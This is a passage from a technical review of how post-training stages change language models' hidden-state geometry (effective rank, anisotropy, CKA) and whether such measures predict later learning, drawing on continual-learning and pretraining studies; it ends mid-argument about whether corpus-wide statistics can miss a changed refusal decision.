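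The choice of formula may explain the discrepancy. In a middle layer of the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found a value of 0.001 using eigenvalues, compared with 0.19 in the last layer. Scaling every token's vector to the same length raised the middle-layer value to 0.30. With the same scaling, using singular values gave between 0.70 and 0.80 in both layers, a range that includes 0.74. Excluding extreme tokens also affects the value. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) leaves out unusually long vectors and reports an effective rank of around 90 per cent of the dimension in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The value of 0.74 is therefore possible, but probably not with the stated formula applied to all tokens in all layers. If Liu and colleagues used singular values, the fall from 0.74 to 0.58 would probably be larger with eigenvalues.

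The base model's anisotropy of 0.08 is unusually low. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found average cosines of 0.84 to 0.95 across the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model family. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 for Pythia. Anisotropy depends on the model, the tokens and whether the values are centred, and the column in the detailed table is not labelled as centred or uncentred.

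If the column is uncentred, the rise from 0.08 to 0.19 could have occurred without the hidden states moving closer together. By the earlier formula for average cosine, this would happen if the squared length of the mean grew from 9 to 23 per cent of the total variance while the variance stayed the same. A rise is also not necessarily harmful. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) adapted the language model GPT-J to eight datasets by reducing the rank of some of its weights, and the versions whose hidden states pointed in more similar directions were more accurate.

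The first SFT stage is easier to compare with other work. Zhao and colleagues compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found that effective rank followed nearly the same curve across the layers in both versions. In the largest model, CKA fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. A drop in effective rank from 0.74 to 0.71 after general SFT, with a CKA of 0.93, is roughly in line with this. The larger changes come only after several stages, which Zhao and colleagues did not study.

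### Gaps in the published account

The main analysis is a regression that predicts the future-task score from effective rank, anisotropy, CKA, logit entropy and LoRA overlap, allowing for differences between model families and sequences. It is meant to show whether geometry improves the prediction beyond what the current target score, validation loss and number of training tokens provide. This is the right question, but the paper reports no coefficients, so readers can't tell how much each measure contributes or whether any of them matters once the amount of training is included.

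For several of the controls, too, the tables give the expected interpretation or the evidence needed, but not the outcome. One good check, for example, is to add random adapters that teach the model nothing. Liu and colleagues say their claim would be weaker if these produced the same signal. A numerical result for that check would be more useful than another sequence with the same downward trend.

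Liu and colleagues also write that the target-domain score rises monotonically, but their printed values dip from 67.5 to 66.9. More seriously, their printed formula for CKA omits centring. Without centring, the shared mean adds a positive constant to every entry in both tables of dot products and pushes the score towards 1. If the anisotropy values are uncentred and the participation ratios are around 500, the base and safety checkpoints would score about 0.87 even if their centred hidden states had nothing in common. The reported 0.72 is lower, so the calculation probably did include centring, but only the code could confirm this. Liu and colleagues describe a package of scripts, commands and configuration files for every main experiment, which should make this easy to check.

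There is little independent evidence on the central claim, and neither study described here repeats the original experiment. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on three SFT tasks in sequence made later tasks only mildly harder to fit. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the effective rank of the output matrix did not reliably predict fine-tuning performance.

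Liu and colleagues note that results from models of this size may not carry over to the largest ones, and that DPO is only a stand-in for the reinforcement learning that companies use. They warn that the measures depend on the reference corpus, the choice of tokens, centring, and whether the model reads stored responses or writes its own. They accept that a correlation between concentration and poor learning is not enough, and that the best evidence would come from reducing concentration while holding target performance, training tokens and adapter size constant. They conclude that some sequences of fine-tuning stages produce measurable concentration, which can forecast later plasticity, but they do not claim that post-training always causes collapse.

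They also advise against relying on the combined collapse index. A stage might lower effective rank while making different domains easier to tell apart, or leave the rank unchanged while making the model much more confident, and a single number would not distinguish these cases. They therefore report the index only after the separate measures. But their comparison of data types across models pairs each future-task score with the index alone, so it cannot show whether safety training stands out because of its geometry or because it makes the model's predictions more confident.

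## Why one study finds contraction and another expansion

Liu and colleagues found that effective rank fell at each of the four SFT stages in their detailed sequence and rose only in the general refresh that followed. Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that it rose during SFT and DPO and fell only during RLVR. Their printed formulas for effective rank differ only in that one divides by the dimension. But the two groups measured different tokens in different layers on different texts, so both results could be right.

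### Effective rank during pretraining

Li and colleagues took 15,000 passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and cut each to at most 512 tokens. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each passage and computed effective rank and the decay exponent. They did this for checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank fell, rose and then fell again.

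The first fall was brief and came while the learning rate was still increasing. An OLMo 2 checkpoint from this period did little more than repeat the same few words.

Effective rank then grew two- to threefold. Over the same period, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble those of a lookup that finds the longest string of preceding tokens that appears in the training data and counts which tokens followed it. The resemblance peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off or declined slightly.

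During the final contraction, the models improved most on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Li and colleagues think these questions require the model to connect words that are far apart. Across the checkpoints of each model, accuracy on the SciQ science questions also tended to be higher when effective rank was lower, with correlations from −0.62 to −0.89. These correlations show that a model can improve while its effective rank falls, but not that contraction helps, because accuracy tends to rise with training however the geometry changes.

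Two versions of Li and colleagues' abstract describe this contraction differently. In the published version, the model preserves variance along the dominant directions and loses it along the others. In the version on Google's research site, the hidden states expand only along the dominant directions, so no direction has to lose variance. Effective rank alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

To explain the phases, they trained a small linear model with the same cross-entropy loss. It went through all three phases only if some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. If either condition was missing, effective rank kept rising after the first phase. They also prove that each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its size, which they interpret as a bias towards dominant directions. But if every singular value grew by the same percentage,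 effective rank would not change. For it to fall, the larger values must grow by a higher percentage, and in the equations this depends on how well each value's direction lines up with the model's current errors.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, and both conditions still hold. That loss expanded representations at one point in pretraining and contracted them at another, so there is no strong theoretical reason to expect SFT always to change effective rank in the same direction.

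### The three stages of Tülu 3.1

To study post-training, Li and colleagues used Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model made from Llama 3.1 by SFT, DPO and RLVR. They reran SFT and DPO with the published settings to get checkpoints from within those two stages. Effective rank rose steadily through SFT and DPO, then fell steadily through RLVR. They could not repeat the training with several random seeds, so their error bars show variation between subsets of the texts, not between training runs.

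They suggest that SFT expands the hidden states because the model memorizes individual instructions. If training on one example hardly affects the model's response to others, each example can push the hidden states in its own direction. Wang's experiment with eight repeated examples, described earlier, fits this idea because effective rank rose most in the branch that overfitted. But Tülu's SFT data are far larger and more varied, so the same mechanism may not be responsible there.

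Their account of DPO relies on its formula. Let r_w be the score of the preferred response and r_l that of the rejected one. Each score is a constant times the log of a ratio, the probability the model gives the response divided by the probability its frozen starting version gives it. With σ as the logistic function, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) = −log [exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l))]

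The right-hand side has the form of a contrastive loss with one negative example. In image research, contrastive losses are used to train a model to match two altered copies of a picture and tell them apart from other pictures, which tends to raise effective rank. Li and colleagues expect DPO to raise it too.

DPO may not be similar enough to contrastive learning for us to expect the same expansion. In a typical contrastive image model, the score is the similarity between two embeddings, so reducing the loss directly pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart. DPO's scores are log-probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, so its loss can fall without the hidden states of different prompts moving apart. Liu and colleagues expect DPO to concentrate representations because it widens the margin between preferred and rejected responses, which they say amplifies anisotropy. Both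 groups could be right, since a shift in the mean can raise average cosine while effective rank also rises.

Li and colleagues suggest that RLVR strengthens rewarded behaviour the model already has, and so concentrates the hidden states along the directions involved. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) offers some indirect support. It finds the rotation that best aligns the hidden states from before training with those from after. This rotation mixed many coordinates together for SFT, but for RLVR, even after prolonged training, it matched almost every coordinate with a single counterpart. The RLVR result fits the idea that RLVR reuses existing features, but it doesn't help predict effective rank, because rotation doesn't change effective rank.

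### More attempts at the same problem

Li and colleagues link the contraction under RLVR to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They sampled 512 answers to each problem in AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would be correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat the DPO model it started from when k was 16, but when k was 256 it did worse than both the DPO model and a checkpoint from partway through RLVR.

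An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model solves an easier problem in 10 per cent of attempts and a harder one in 1 per cent, and that after RLVR it solves the easier problem in 50 per cent of attempts and the harder one in 0.1 per cent.

| | Average chance of success in 16 attempts | Average chance of success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 48% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 61% |

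The trained model is much more reliable on the easier problem, but it has nearly stopped producing the rare answers that solved the harder one. It does better overall when each model gets only a few attempts, but the starting model solves both problems when given hundreds.

The AMC-23 result is good evidence that RLVR narrowed what this model tries on hard problems, but weaker evidence that changes in its hidden states are the reason. Effective rank and success at 256 attempts both declined as RLVR went on, so they would correlate even if they had separate causes. Effective rank was also measured on web pages, whereas success was measured on mathematics problems. On their project page, Li and colleagues say only that they "believe" the fall in rank helps to explain the result, and in the paper they call their findings primarily correlational.

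There is also some evidence against a general link between effective rank and the variety of a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning traces removed most of the base model's variety in Olmo 3. SFT should have increased variety if higher rank meant more varied answers. This is only a reason for doubt, because nobody has measured both rank and variety in the same SFT run, and the models and data differ.

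### Longer pretraining and the choice of SFT data

Li and colleagues also tested whether higher effective rank makes a model more sensitive to its SFT data. They took pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and fine-tuned two copies of each, one on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and the other on AlpacaFarm, which suits the AlpacaEval chat test. A language model judged the two copies' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. From earlier to later checkpoints, effective rank rose and the Anthropic copy's win rate against the AlpacaFarm copy fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

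Li and colleagues conclude that base models with longer pretraining and higher effective rank are more sensitive to a change in the data. The Anthropic version's win rate against the AlpacaFarm version did fall, with the odds against it going from about 6 to 1 to about 10 to 1. But that could happen because the Anthropic version got worse or because the AlpacaFarm version got better, and another comparison favours the second explanation. When the judge compared Anthropic versions with one another, those made from later checkpoints won nearly half the time against the one made from the final checkpoint. Their quality had therefore stopped changing much, so the growing gap may mostly reflect a better AlpacaFarm version.

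Loss on held-out text followed a similar pattern. With more pretraining, the Anthropic version's loss on Anthropic data kept falling, while its loss on AlpacaFarm data levelled off or rose slightly. This is less alarming than a general loss of robustness, because longer pretraining still helped on familiar data.

This experiment varies the length of pretraining and measures effective rank in the base model, before SFT. It therefore cannot show what happens when SFT itself raises or lowers effective rank, even though Li and colleagues present it as a test of their account of SFT.

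### Where the two studies actually disagree

The disagreement is smaller than the summaries suggest. Liu and colleagues did not study RLVR, and their tables do not include effective rank after DPO, while Li and colleagues did not study a chain of specialized SFT stages. The only stage for which both report a direction is general SFT of a base model. Liu and colleagues report only a small fall at that stage, and Zhao and colleagues found almost no change. A modest difference in method could reverse the sign of an effect this small.

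| Difference | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Last token of each text | Tokens from the whole text | Separate spans in the LoRA chain, no last-token comparison |
| Layers | Last layer | All layers | Same phases in other layers, pretraining only |
| Reference texts | Web pages | Prompts and responses of six kinds | Same phases on other datasets, pretraining only |
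| Weights trained | All | LoRA, rank 16 | One full fine-tuning run, no figures |
| SFT data | One broad mixture | Broad, then specialized | Wang's branches, one small model |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 1 to 7 billion | None with everything else fixed |

The choice of tokens seems to me a leading candidate, and it needs the most explanation.

 

A passage of several hundred tokens contributes one hidden state to the last-token measure and hundreds to the pooled measure, so the first could rise while the second fell. Liu and colleagues report that safety training concentrates hidden states especially in the late parts of responses, and that long reasoning traces mostly affect late tokens. A measure taken at the end of a web page might miss both effects. The last-token measure also excludes the first token, whose very long vector can shift the pooled measure by itself.

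The reference texts could matter just as much. Most of the texts Liu and colleagues used resemble the data in their training stages. SFT might teach a model to treat all refusals alike while leaving its hidden states for ordinary web pages as varied as before, or more so. Liu and colleagues list comparisons among their fixed texts, texts from the target domain, general texts and the model's own output, but give no numbers.

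The choice of layer alone is less likely to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues find the strongest narrowing in the middle and late layers, so the last layer should show at least some narrowing.

Training all the weights does not guarantee expansion either. When Wang did so, effective rank fell in one branch and rose in others, so data and settings alone can reverse the direction of change. For the disputed stage, however, both groups used broad instruction data, so specialization cannot explain the disagreement. Model size is also a weak explanation, since Liu and colleagues include models with 7 billion parameters, close to Tülu's 8 billion.

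The studies may also disagree because they use different formulas for effective rank. The values that Liu and colleagues report are easier to explain if they used singular values rather than eigenvalues. Suppose one direction has 90 per cent of the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, and training changes this to four equal directions. Effective rank then rises from 2.2 to 4 if computed from eigenvalues, but falls from 59 to 4 if computed from singular values.

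Even with the same formula for the spectrum, the choice of summary statistic can determine whether a study finds contraction or expansion. In *GeoMathCode*, Zhang, Dai and Freitas (2026) fine-tuned models that solve geometry problems from text and diagrams, and measured the hidden states at the tokens that introduce each step of a solution. In two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, SFT raised effective rank but lowered the participation ratio. One would expect this if variance grew along the largest directions and also spread into many minor ones. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 32 to 48 per cent, so neither change was a sign of failure in that model.

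This result supports expansion under SFT, but with two reservations. Zhang and colleagues let each model write its own solutions, so the texts changed along with the weights. There were also only about 1,000 test problems, so each step has at most about 1,000 hidden states, few enough for sampling bias to matter.

### An experiment that would decide

Much of this question can be answered without new training. A researcher could take the Tülu checkpoints and a LoRA chain trained with the recipe of Liu and colleagues, and apply both the pooled and last-token measures to each. If the Tülu models contract under the pooled measure, or the LoRA chain expands under the last-token measure, the direction of the change depends on the measure. If the Tülu models expand and the LoRA chain contracts under both measures, the difference comes from the training.

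In the first case, testing every combination of two token choices, two layers and two sets of reference texts would take eight measurements per checkpoint, and would show which choice matters or whether two of them interact. A researcher who saved the full spectrum each time could also compare formulas without measuring again, by computing effective rank from eigenvalues and from singular values, the participation ratio and the total variance.

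In the second case, the researcher would have to train new models. They could run SFT on one base model, both with LoRA and with all weights, each on broad and on specialized data. With three random seeds, that makes 12 runs, and repeating them on a larger model of the same family would test the effect of model size. LoRA often changes a model less in the same number of steps, so the researcher should compare the runs at equal training loss as well as at equal steps. Otherwise, a difference between LoRA and full training might only show that one had learned less.

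## Whether low rank predicts worse later learning

A change in effective rank matters mostly if it makes the next task easier or harder to learn. The idea that low rank makes learning harder comes from continual learning, which studies networks trained on one task after another without being reinitialized. Researchers in that field have measured both rank and plasticity, the ability to keep learning, in the same networks. Some also raised the rank deliberately and found that this alone did not preserve plasticity.

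### Two thousand image tasks

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on a sequence of 2,000 tasks built from ImageNet. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart from 600 training pictures of each. It kept its weights between tasks, except those of the output layer, which were reset to zero. Accuracy on new pictures fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last, about what a linear network achieves. The pairs of objects came in random order, so the later tasks were no harder on average, and the fall in accuracy means the network had become worse at learning.

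To look for causes, they used a problem that needed less compute, in which a network learns to recognize handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. Each of the 800 tasks used a new scrambling of the same 60,000 images. As accuracy declined, the effective rank of the hidden layers fell, the weights grew, and up to a quarter of the units became inactive, meaning they output zero for every image. An inactive unit receives no gradient, so ordinary training can hardly revive it.

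Dohare and colleagues call these three changes correlates of the loss of plasticity, each of which partly explains it. They argue that each task leaves behind a low-rank solution, in which most units provide little information for the next task to build on. But the three changes happened together, so results from ordinary training cannot show which of them caused the loss. Other training methods separate them to some extent.

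| Training method | Effective rank | Size of weights | Inactive units | Accuracy on later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Falls | Grows | Increase | Falls |
| Penalty on large weights (L2) | Lower than ordinary | Stops growing | More than ordinary | Falls less |
| Shrinking weights and adding noise | Lower than ordinary, higher than L2 | Stops growing | Fewer than ordinary | Hardly falls |
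| Switching off random units (dropout) | About the same as ordinary | About the same | About the same | Falls more |
| Resetting little-used units | Higher than ordinary | Stays small | Almost none | Does not fall |

The L2 penalty and the method that shrinks weights both lowered the effective rank but still preserved more plasticity than ordinary training. Dropout left effective rank, the number of inactive units and weight size nearly unchanged, and made learning worse. Among the three methods that helped, higher rank went with better learning, but so did fewer inactive units. Weight size fits the results better, since every method that limited it reduced the loss of plasticity.

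It is also uncertain how much of this applies to post-training. The full ImageNet sequence took six million weight updates, about 3,000 per task, whereas a language model goes through only a few post-training stages. The image networks also sometimes improved over the first few tasks before they declined. Long sequences of tasks can destroy plasticity in small networks, but four or eight stages may be too few to do so in a large one.

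### Raising the rank deliberately

If low rank causes the loss of plasticity, a network whose rank stays high should keep learning. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, using 1,280 images of digits with randomly shuffled labels. In each task, the network had 200 passes through the images to memorize the labels, which were then reshuffled. They added a loss penalty that pushes the largest and smallest singular values of the hidden states closer together. The penalty kept the rank high, but the network still lost plasticity. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, both the rank and the error rose.

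They also found that networks with the tanh activation function, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1, lost rank from task to task but kept learning these labels as well as before. High rank was therefore not necessary for plasticity in this experiment, just as it was not sufficient in the other, although tanh networks did lose plasticity on the full set of digits.

Lewandowski and colleagues also looked for exceptions to the other proposed causes. With one activation function, plasticity fell while the average size of the weight updates rose, so weights that had stopped changing could not explain the loss. They also cite Lyle and colleagues (2023), who concluded that weight growth is not necessarily a cause. Lyle and colleagues found that the longer a network trained on a first task, the more slowly it learned a second one, so training length is itself a predictor, even with only two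 tasks.

### Curvature at the start of a new task

Lewandowski and colleagues favour an explanation based on the curvature of the loss rather than on the hidden states. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and each of its eigenvalues is the curvature along one direction in weight space. At the start of each new task, they counted how many of the Hessian's singular values were needed to make up 99 per cent of their sum. The count fell when networks lost plasticity on four image problems, and it fell less in networks that kept learning.

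The evidence for curvature, like the early evidence for rank, is mostly correlational, since curvature fell along with the ability to learn later tasks. The full Hessian has one row for every weight, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximated it from the gradients of individual examples, and the approximation became less accurate in later tasks. They also don't know why training removes curvature. In their experiments, however, the link between curvature and later learning had no exceptions, while the link for effective rank did.

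Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain why lost curvature would slow learning. They study a simplified network whose outputs depend linearly on its weights. Let r be the list of its errors on the training examples, η the learning rate, and G the table of dot products between the gradients of its outputs. With a squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent gives

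r_new = (I − ηG) r_old

Each step therefore multiplies the error along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ by (1 − ηλ), as in the earlier linear regression. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01 and training runs for 1,000 steps. If λ is 1, almost none of the error remains. If λ is 0.1, 37 per cent remains, and if λ is 0.01, 90 per cent does.

Prakash and colleagues call a direction fast if its error shrinks below a chosen fraction within the budget. Training can succeed only if nearly all of the new task's initial error lies along fast directions, or if that error is already small. They define spectral collapse as the loss of so many fast directions that training can no longer succeed. For the losses used in classification, a weighted version of G has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a standard approximation to the Hessian, which links the argument to curvature.

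Whether low rank hurts later learning depends on the new task as well as on the network. A network that learns quickly along only ten directions can learn a task whose error lies along those ten, while a network with a thousand such directions can fail on a task whose error lies elsewhere. Counting directions on a fixed reference corpus cannot distinguish these cases, because the corpus contains no information about what the next task will require.

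### How hidden states enter into it

The rank of the hidden states does matter in the theory. Prakash and colleagues approximate the curvature of one layer as the Kronecker product of two matrices. One describes the layer's inputs, which are the hidden states from the layer below, and the other describes the gradients that flow back to its outputs. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are all the products of one eigenvalue from each matrix, so the curvature's effective rank under this approximation is the product of the two matrices' effective ranks.

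If the inputs have an effective rank of 100 and the gradients have an effective rank of 50, the product is 5,000. Halving the inputs' effective rank reduces the product to 2,500 if the gradients' effective rank stays the same, but the product remains 5,000 if the gradients' effective rank doubles. Measuring hidden states alone covers only one of the two factors.

The matrix of inputs is also uncentred, unlike the covariance matrix, so a large shared mean adds a dominant direction to it. A stage that only shifted the mean could therefore reduce the effective rank of this layer's curvature without changing the covariance spectrum. In this one respect, the anisotropy of uncentred hidden states may be more relevant to later learning than the usual effective rank.

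Prakash and colleagues used the theory to design a penalty that raises the effective rank of the inputs. They tested it on the scrambled digits, the ImageNet pairs, a set of pictures with new categories added over time, and a simulated robot walking on ground with changing friction. With the rank penalty alone, the networks lost plasticity in all four settings. The L2 penalty alone preserved plasticity in most of them but not on the ImageNet pairs. Only the two penalties together preserved it in all four.

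The ImageNet result is the best evidence that rank has some causal effect, because L2 failed on its own but succeeded when the rank penalty was added. It suggests that a higher rank helps only when something else limits the size of the weights. But a rank penalty changes the weights in many ways, and the improvement could come from a change other than the higher rank.

### Forgetting and inactive units

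*Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) makes a stronger case for a link between rank and performance, although its experiments concern forgetting rather than new learning. Zhu and Jin trained four kinds of image network on sequences of 5 or 20 tasks. In a simple network with no protection against forgetting, the effective rank of the hidden states fell from about 45 at the second task to about 12 at the fourth, as accuracy on old tasks collapsed. In a larger network, rank fell almost to zero and accuracy to about 20 per cent. Mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into the training kept rank up and accuracy near 80 per cent.

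Zhu and Jin conclude that collapse drives forgetting. But training on stored examples would reduce forgetting whatever happened to the rank, because the network keeps training on the old tasks. Two of their results also count against a close link between rank and forgetting. A recurrent network had a low rank under every training method, yet it forgot almost nothing when it trained on stored examples. A simple network that trained to reproduce its own earlier outputs kept a steady rank, then suddenly began to forget at the fifth task.

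In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) measured each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which it is active. On the ImageNet pairs, ordinary training drove most firing rates towards zero as accuracy fell. Resetting inactive units, a known remedy, removed most of the zero rates but left many units firing on 75 to 95 per cent of inputs, and it worked less well than the other remedies.

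A unit that is always active passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so it no longer helps the network represent anything non-linear. Effective rank would not reveal this, because the unit's output still varies between inputs and adds to the variance. Robine and colleagues then controlled the firing rates directly by adjusting an offset for each unit, which matched or exceeded the reset methods on both of their image benchmarks. Changing firing rates therefore helped, but nobody has achieved a benefit in these image experiments by raising rank alone. The firing-rate measure depends on units that switch fully on and off, and many language models, including those in the next study, use smoother units.

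### 108 small language models

The February 2026 study by Kulkarni and colleagues provides the most extensive evidence from language models. They pretrained 108 OLMo-style models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size (the number of texts per update), the learning rate, how far the learning rate fell by the end of training, and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. They then tested whether each finished model's geometry, measured mostly by the effective rank of its output matrix, predicted its performance.

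Models with a higher rank usually predicted text better, but the relation was loose. Among models with 28 million parameters, those with almost the same loss had effective ranks from about 40 to 80 per cent of the maximum. The worst models did not have the lowest rank. Loss on ordinary text predicted performance on unfamiliar text much better than rank did.

The training settings explain much of this. Larger batches always raised the rank of the output matrix, but the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the smallest models did best with little of it. Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised the rank and made the loss worse. Training on more text came with a higher rank and a lower loss, but Kulkarni and colleagues held the number of updates fixed in this comparison, so the models that saw more text also used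 larger batches, which could account for the higher rank.

Weight decay makes it particularly hard to read rank as a sign of health, because the same kind of intervention moved rank in opposite directions in two settings. In these language models, stronger decay raised the effective rank of both the hidden states and the output matrix. In the image networks of Dohare and colleagues, the closely related L2 penalty lowered the rank of the hidden layers while preserving plasticity.

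#### Late decline in Pythia

Earlier researchers had blamed low rank for the worsening loss of small Pythia models near the end of pretraining. In Pythia-14M, the rank of the output matrix drops sharply at about that time. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks run one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither its rank nor its performance collapsed.

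Kulkarni and colleagues then trained the same OLMo model with less text and smaller batches. Its rank fell far below that of the first version, but its loss did not get worse. Low rank was therefore not enough to cause the decline. The rank fell gradually in this model and abruptly in Pythia, so a sudden fall might still be a warning sign. They suspect the parallel design or the unusually large top singular value of Pythia's output matrix, but did not test either.

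#### The clearest harm

Low rank did coincide with damage when Kulkarni and colleagues quantized the models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Among the 4-million-parameter models, loss after quantization rose almost steadily as rank fell. Some models trained with weak weight decay had performed well at full precision despite very low rank, but quantization damaged them severely. The pattern was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million.

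A plausible reason is that rounding errors are roughly the same size in every direction, so they swamp the small directions of a matrix and barely affect the large ones. If the model relies on those small directions, it loses what they encode. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that models depend on directions with little variance, but the experiment did not test it.

#### Learning new material

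Kulkarni and colleagues tested later learning by fine-tuning every model on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web pages. They report that no geometric measure reliably predicted the resulting loss on both. This is right for the output matrix, but their correlations for the hidden states are more interesting than that summary suggests.

The table gives partial rank correlations, which adjust for all pretraining settings. A negative number means models with a higher value of the measure reached a lower loss, and so learned better. The last two columns show the extra share of variance each measure explained beyond model size, compute and number of tokens, tested on models left out of the fit.

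| Measure before fine-tuning | Correlation with loss, Python | Correlation with loss, mathematics | Added share, Python | Added share, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, output matrix | −0.199 | −0.216 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Effective rank, hidden states | −0.675 | −0.309 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Average cosine, output matrix | −0.074 | −0.082 | −0.004 | −0.003 |
| Average cosine, hidden states | 0.318 | −0.338 | −0.008 | 0.007 |

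The correlation between effective rank of the hidden states and later learning has the sign that Liu and colleagues would predict in both columns, and it is strong on Python. Kulkarni and colleagues say that the effect does not generalize to mathematics. The correlation is weaker there, but even −0.309 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 108 models were independent cases. The average cosine between hidden states is far less useful, because a higher value predicts better learning on one dataset and worse learning on the other.

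The figure of −0.675 warrants caution. Before adjustment, the correlation on Python was 0.907 in the opposite direction, so models with a higher rank did worse. Adjusting only for model size and the number of tokens gave −0.142. A result that changes this much with the adjustment could easily change again in another set of models. The largest correlation in a comparison of several measures on several tests is also likely to be an overestimate.

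Forgetting showed no such relation to rank. After fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on the kind of text used in pretraining, whatever their rank had been, and the partial correlations for hidden-state rank were close to zero. The models with the weakest weight decay, which had the lowest output-matrix rank, tended to do best on this test. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a low-rank model keeps only the most representative parts of its pretraining data and so has less to forget. Because the test measured retention of old material, this advantage is not evidence that these models learn new material better.

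#### Limits for post-training

These models are tiny by current standards, with only six layers. Their ranks differ because they were pretrained with different settings, whereas post-training changes one model through new data and objectives. Most of the analysis concerns the output matrix, and the hidden states come only from the last layer at the last token. Each model went through a single round of fine-tuning, with nearly fixed settings. Kulkarni and colleagues describe their results as observational, and recommend measuring performance first and never stopping a training run just because its rank is falling.

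### Distance moved and output entropy

Parameter drift, the distance between a model's current weights and its starting weights, is a simpler predictor than any spectrum. If long training reduces plasticity, the models whose weights have moved furthest should learn worst. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two penalties on drift. One keeps every weight close to its own starting value. The other compares each layer's sorted weights with its sorted starting weights, so individual weights can move as long as the layer's distribution stays similar. If two weights start at 1 and −1 and swap values, the first penalty is 8 and the second is 0.

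The second penalty let the weights move further from their initial values, yet it preserved plasticity about as well as the first on the digit problems and gave a lower error on the two harder problems. Distance alone therefore did not determine how well these networks learned. There is reason to expect the same in language models, because the effect of a weight change also depends on its direction. A change to a weight matrix has no effect on the layer's output if the inputs have no component in the direction it acts on, while a change of the same size along a direction that most inputs share affects almost every token.

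Output entropy (the logit entropy in Liu and colleagues' results) is more directly connected to learning when the next stage is reinforcement learning. Because GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, the model learns nothing from a prompt if all 16 answers in the group get the same reward. If the model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, 81 per cent of groups contain both right and wrong answers. That share falls to 15 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent, and to less than 2 per cent at a success rate of 0.1 per cent.

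A stage that makes the model more confident in the wrong approach could therefore drastically slow later reinforcement learning, even if the effective rank of the hidden states stayed the same. Entropy is only a proxy for whether sampled answers earn different rewards. A model can phrase the same wrong answer in 16 different ways, which gives high entropy but no learning signal. A model that is nearly always right has low entropy because it has little left to learn. The argument also doesn't apply to SFT, which supplies the answers.

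### What rank adds to the other predictors

The effective rank of hidden states may help a little in predicting later learning once the amount of training is known. After accounting for model size, compute and tokens, Kulkarni and colleagues found that rank explained a further 5 per cent of the variance in fine-tuning loss on Python and 2.3 per cent on mathematics. However, their token counts varied between separately trained models, whereas rank and training length changed together in the chain of Liu and colleagues.

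Loss predicts a model's performance on unseen text better than effective rank does, but it did not reliably predict fine-tuning results in the 108 models, so another predictor could help. It is unknown whether effective rank is a better candidate than output entropy, because Kulkarni and colleagues did not include entropy, and in the sequence from Liu and colleagues, entropy fitted the future-task scores as well as rank did.

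A fair test would apply the regression that Liu and colleagues describe to many checkpoints that differ in training stages and training length, with several new tasks for each checkpoint. If including rank doesn't improve predictions for unseen checkpoints, rank adds nothing to the other predictors of later learning.

A developer who already has the data for the next stage does not need to predict plasticity from effective rank, because they can measure it directly with a matched training run on a small part of the data. Effective rank could be useful in practice only for tasks that have not been chosen yet, where no trial run is possible. The best evidence for that use so far is a correlation in models with at most 75 million parameters.

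## How a corpus-wide statistic can miss a changed decision

Developers may also want to use geometric statistics to check whether a post-training stage has changed what the model does now, for example whether it still refuses dangerous requests. But effective rank, anisotropy and CKA can all look the same after the stage even if the model's behaviour has changed.

### The argument

The first premise is that a choice between two outputs depends on where the hidden state lies along one direction. A language model scores each token by the dot product of the normalized last hidden state, h, with the token's row in the output matrix. If the rows for tokens a and b are w_a and w_b, the difference between their scores is

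m = (w_a − w_b)·h = w·h

This difference, m, is the decision margin. The probability of a is exp(m) times that of b, so a is more likely when m is positive and b is more likely when m is negative. Moving h any distance at right angles to w does not change the choice between a and b. In earlier layers this holds only for small movements, because later layers are non-linear and the relevant direction varies from text to text.

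The second premise is that effective rank, anisotropy and CKA never refer to w. Over a corpus, the margin has a mean of w·μ and a variance of

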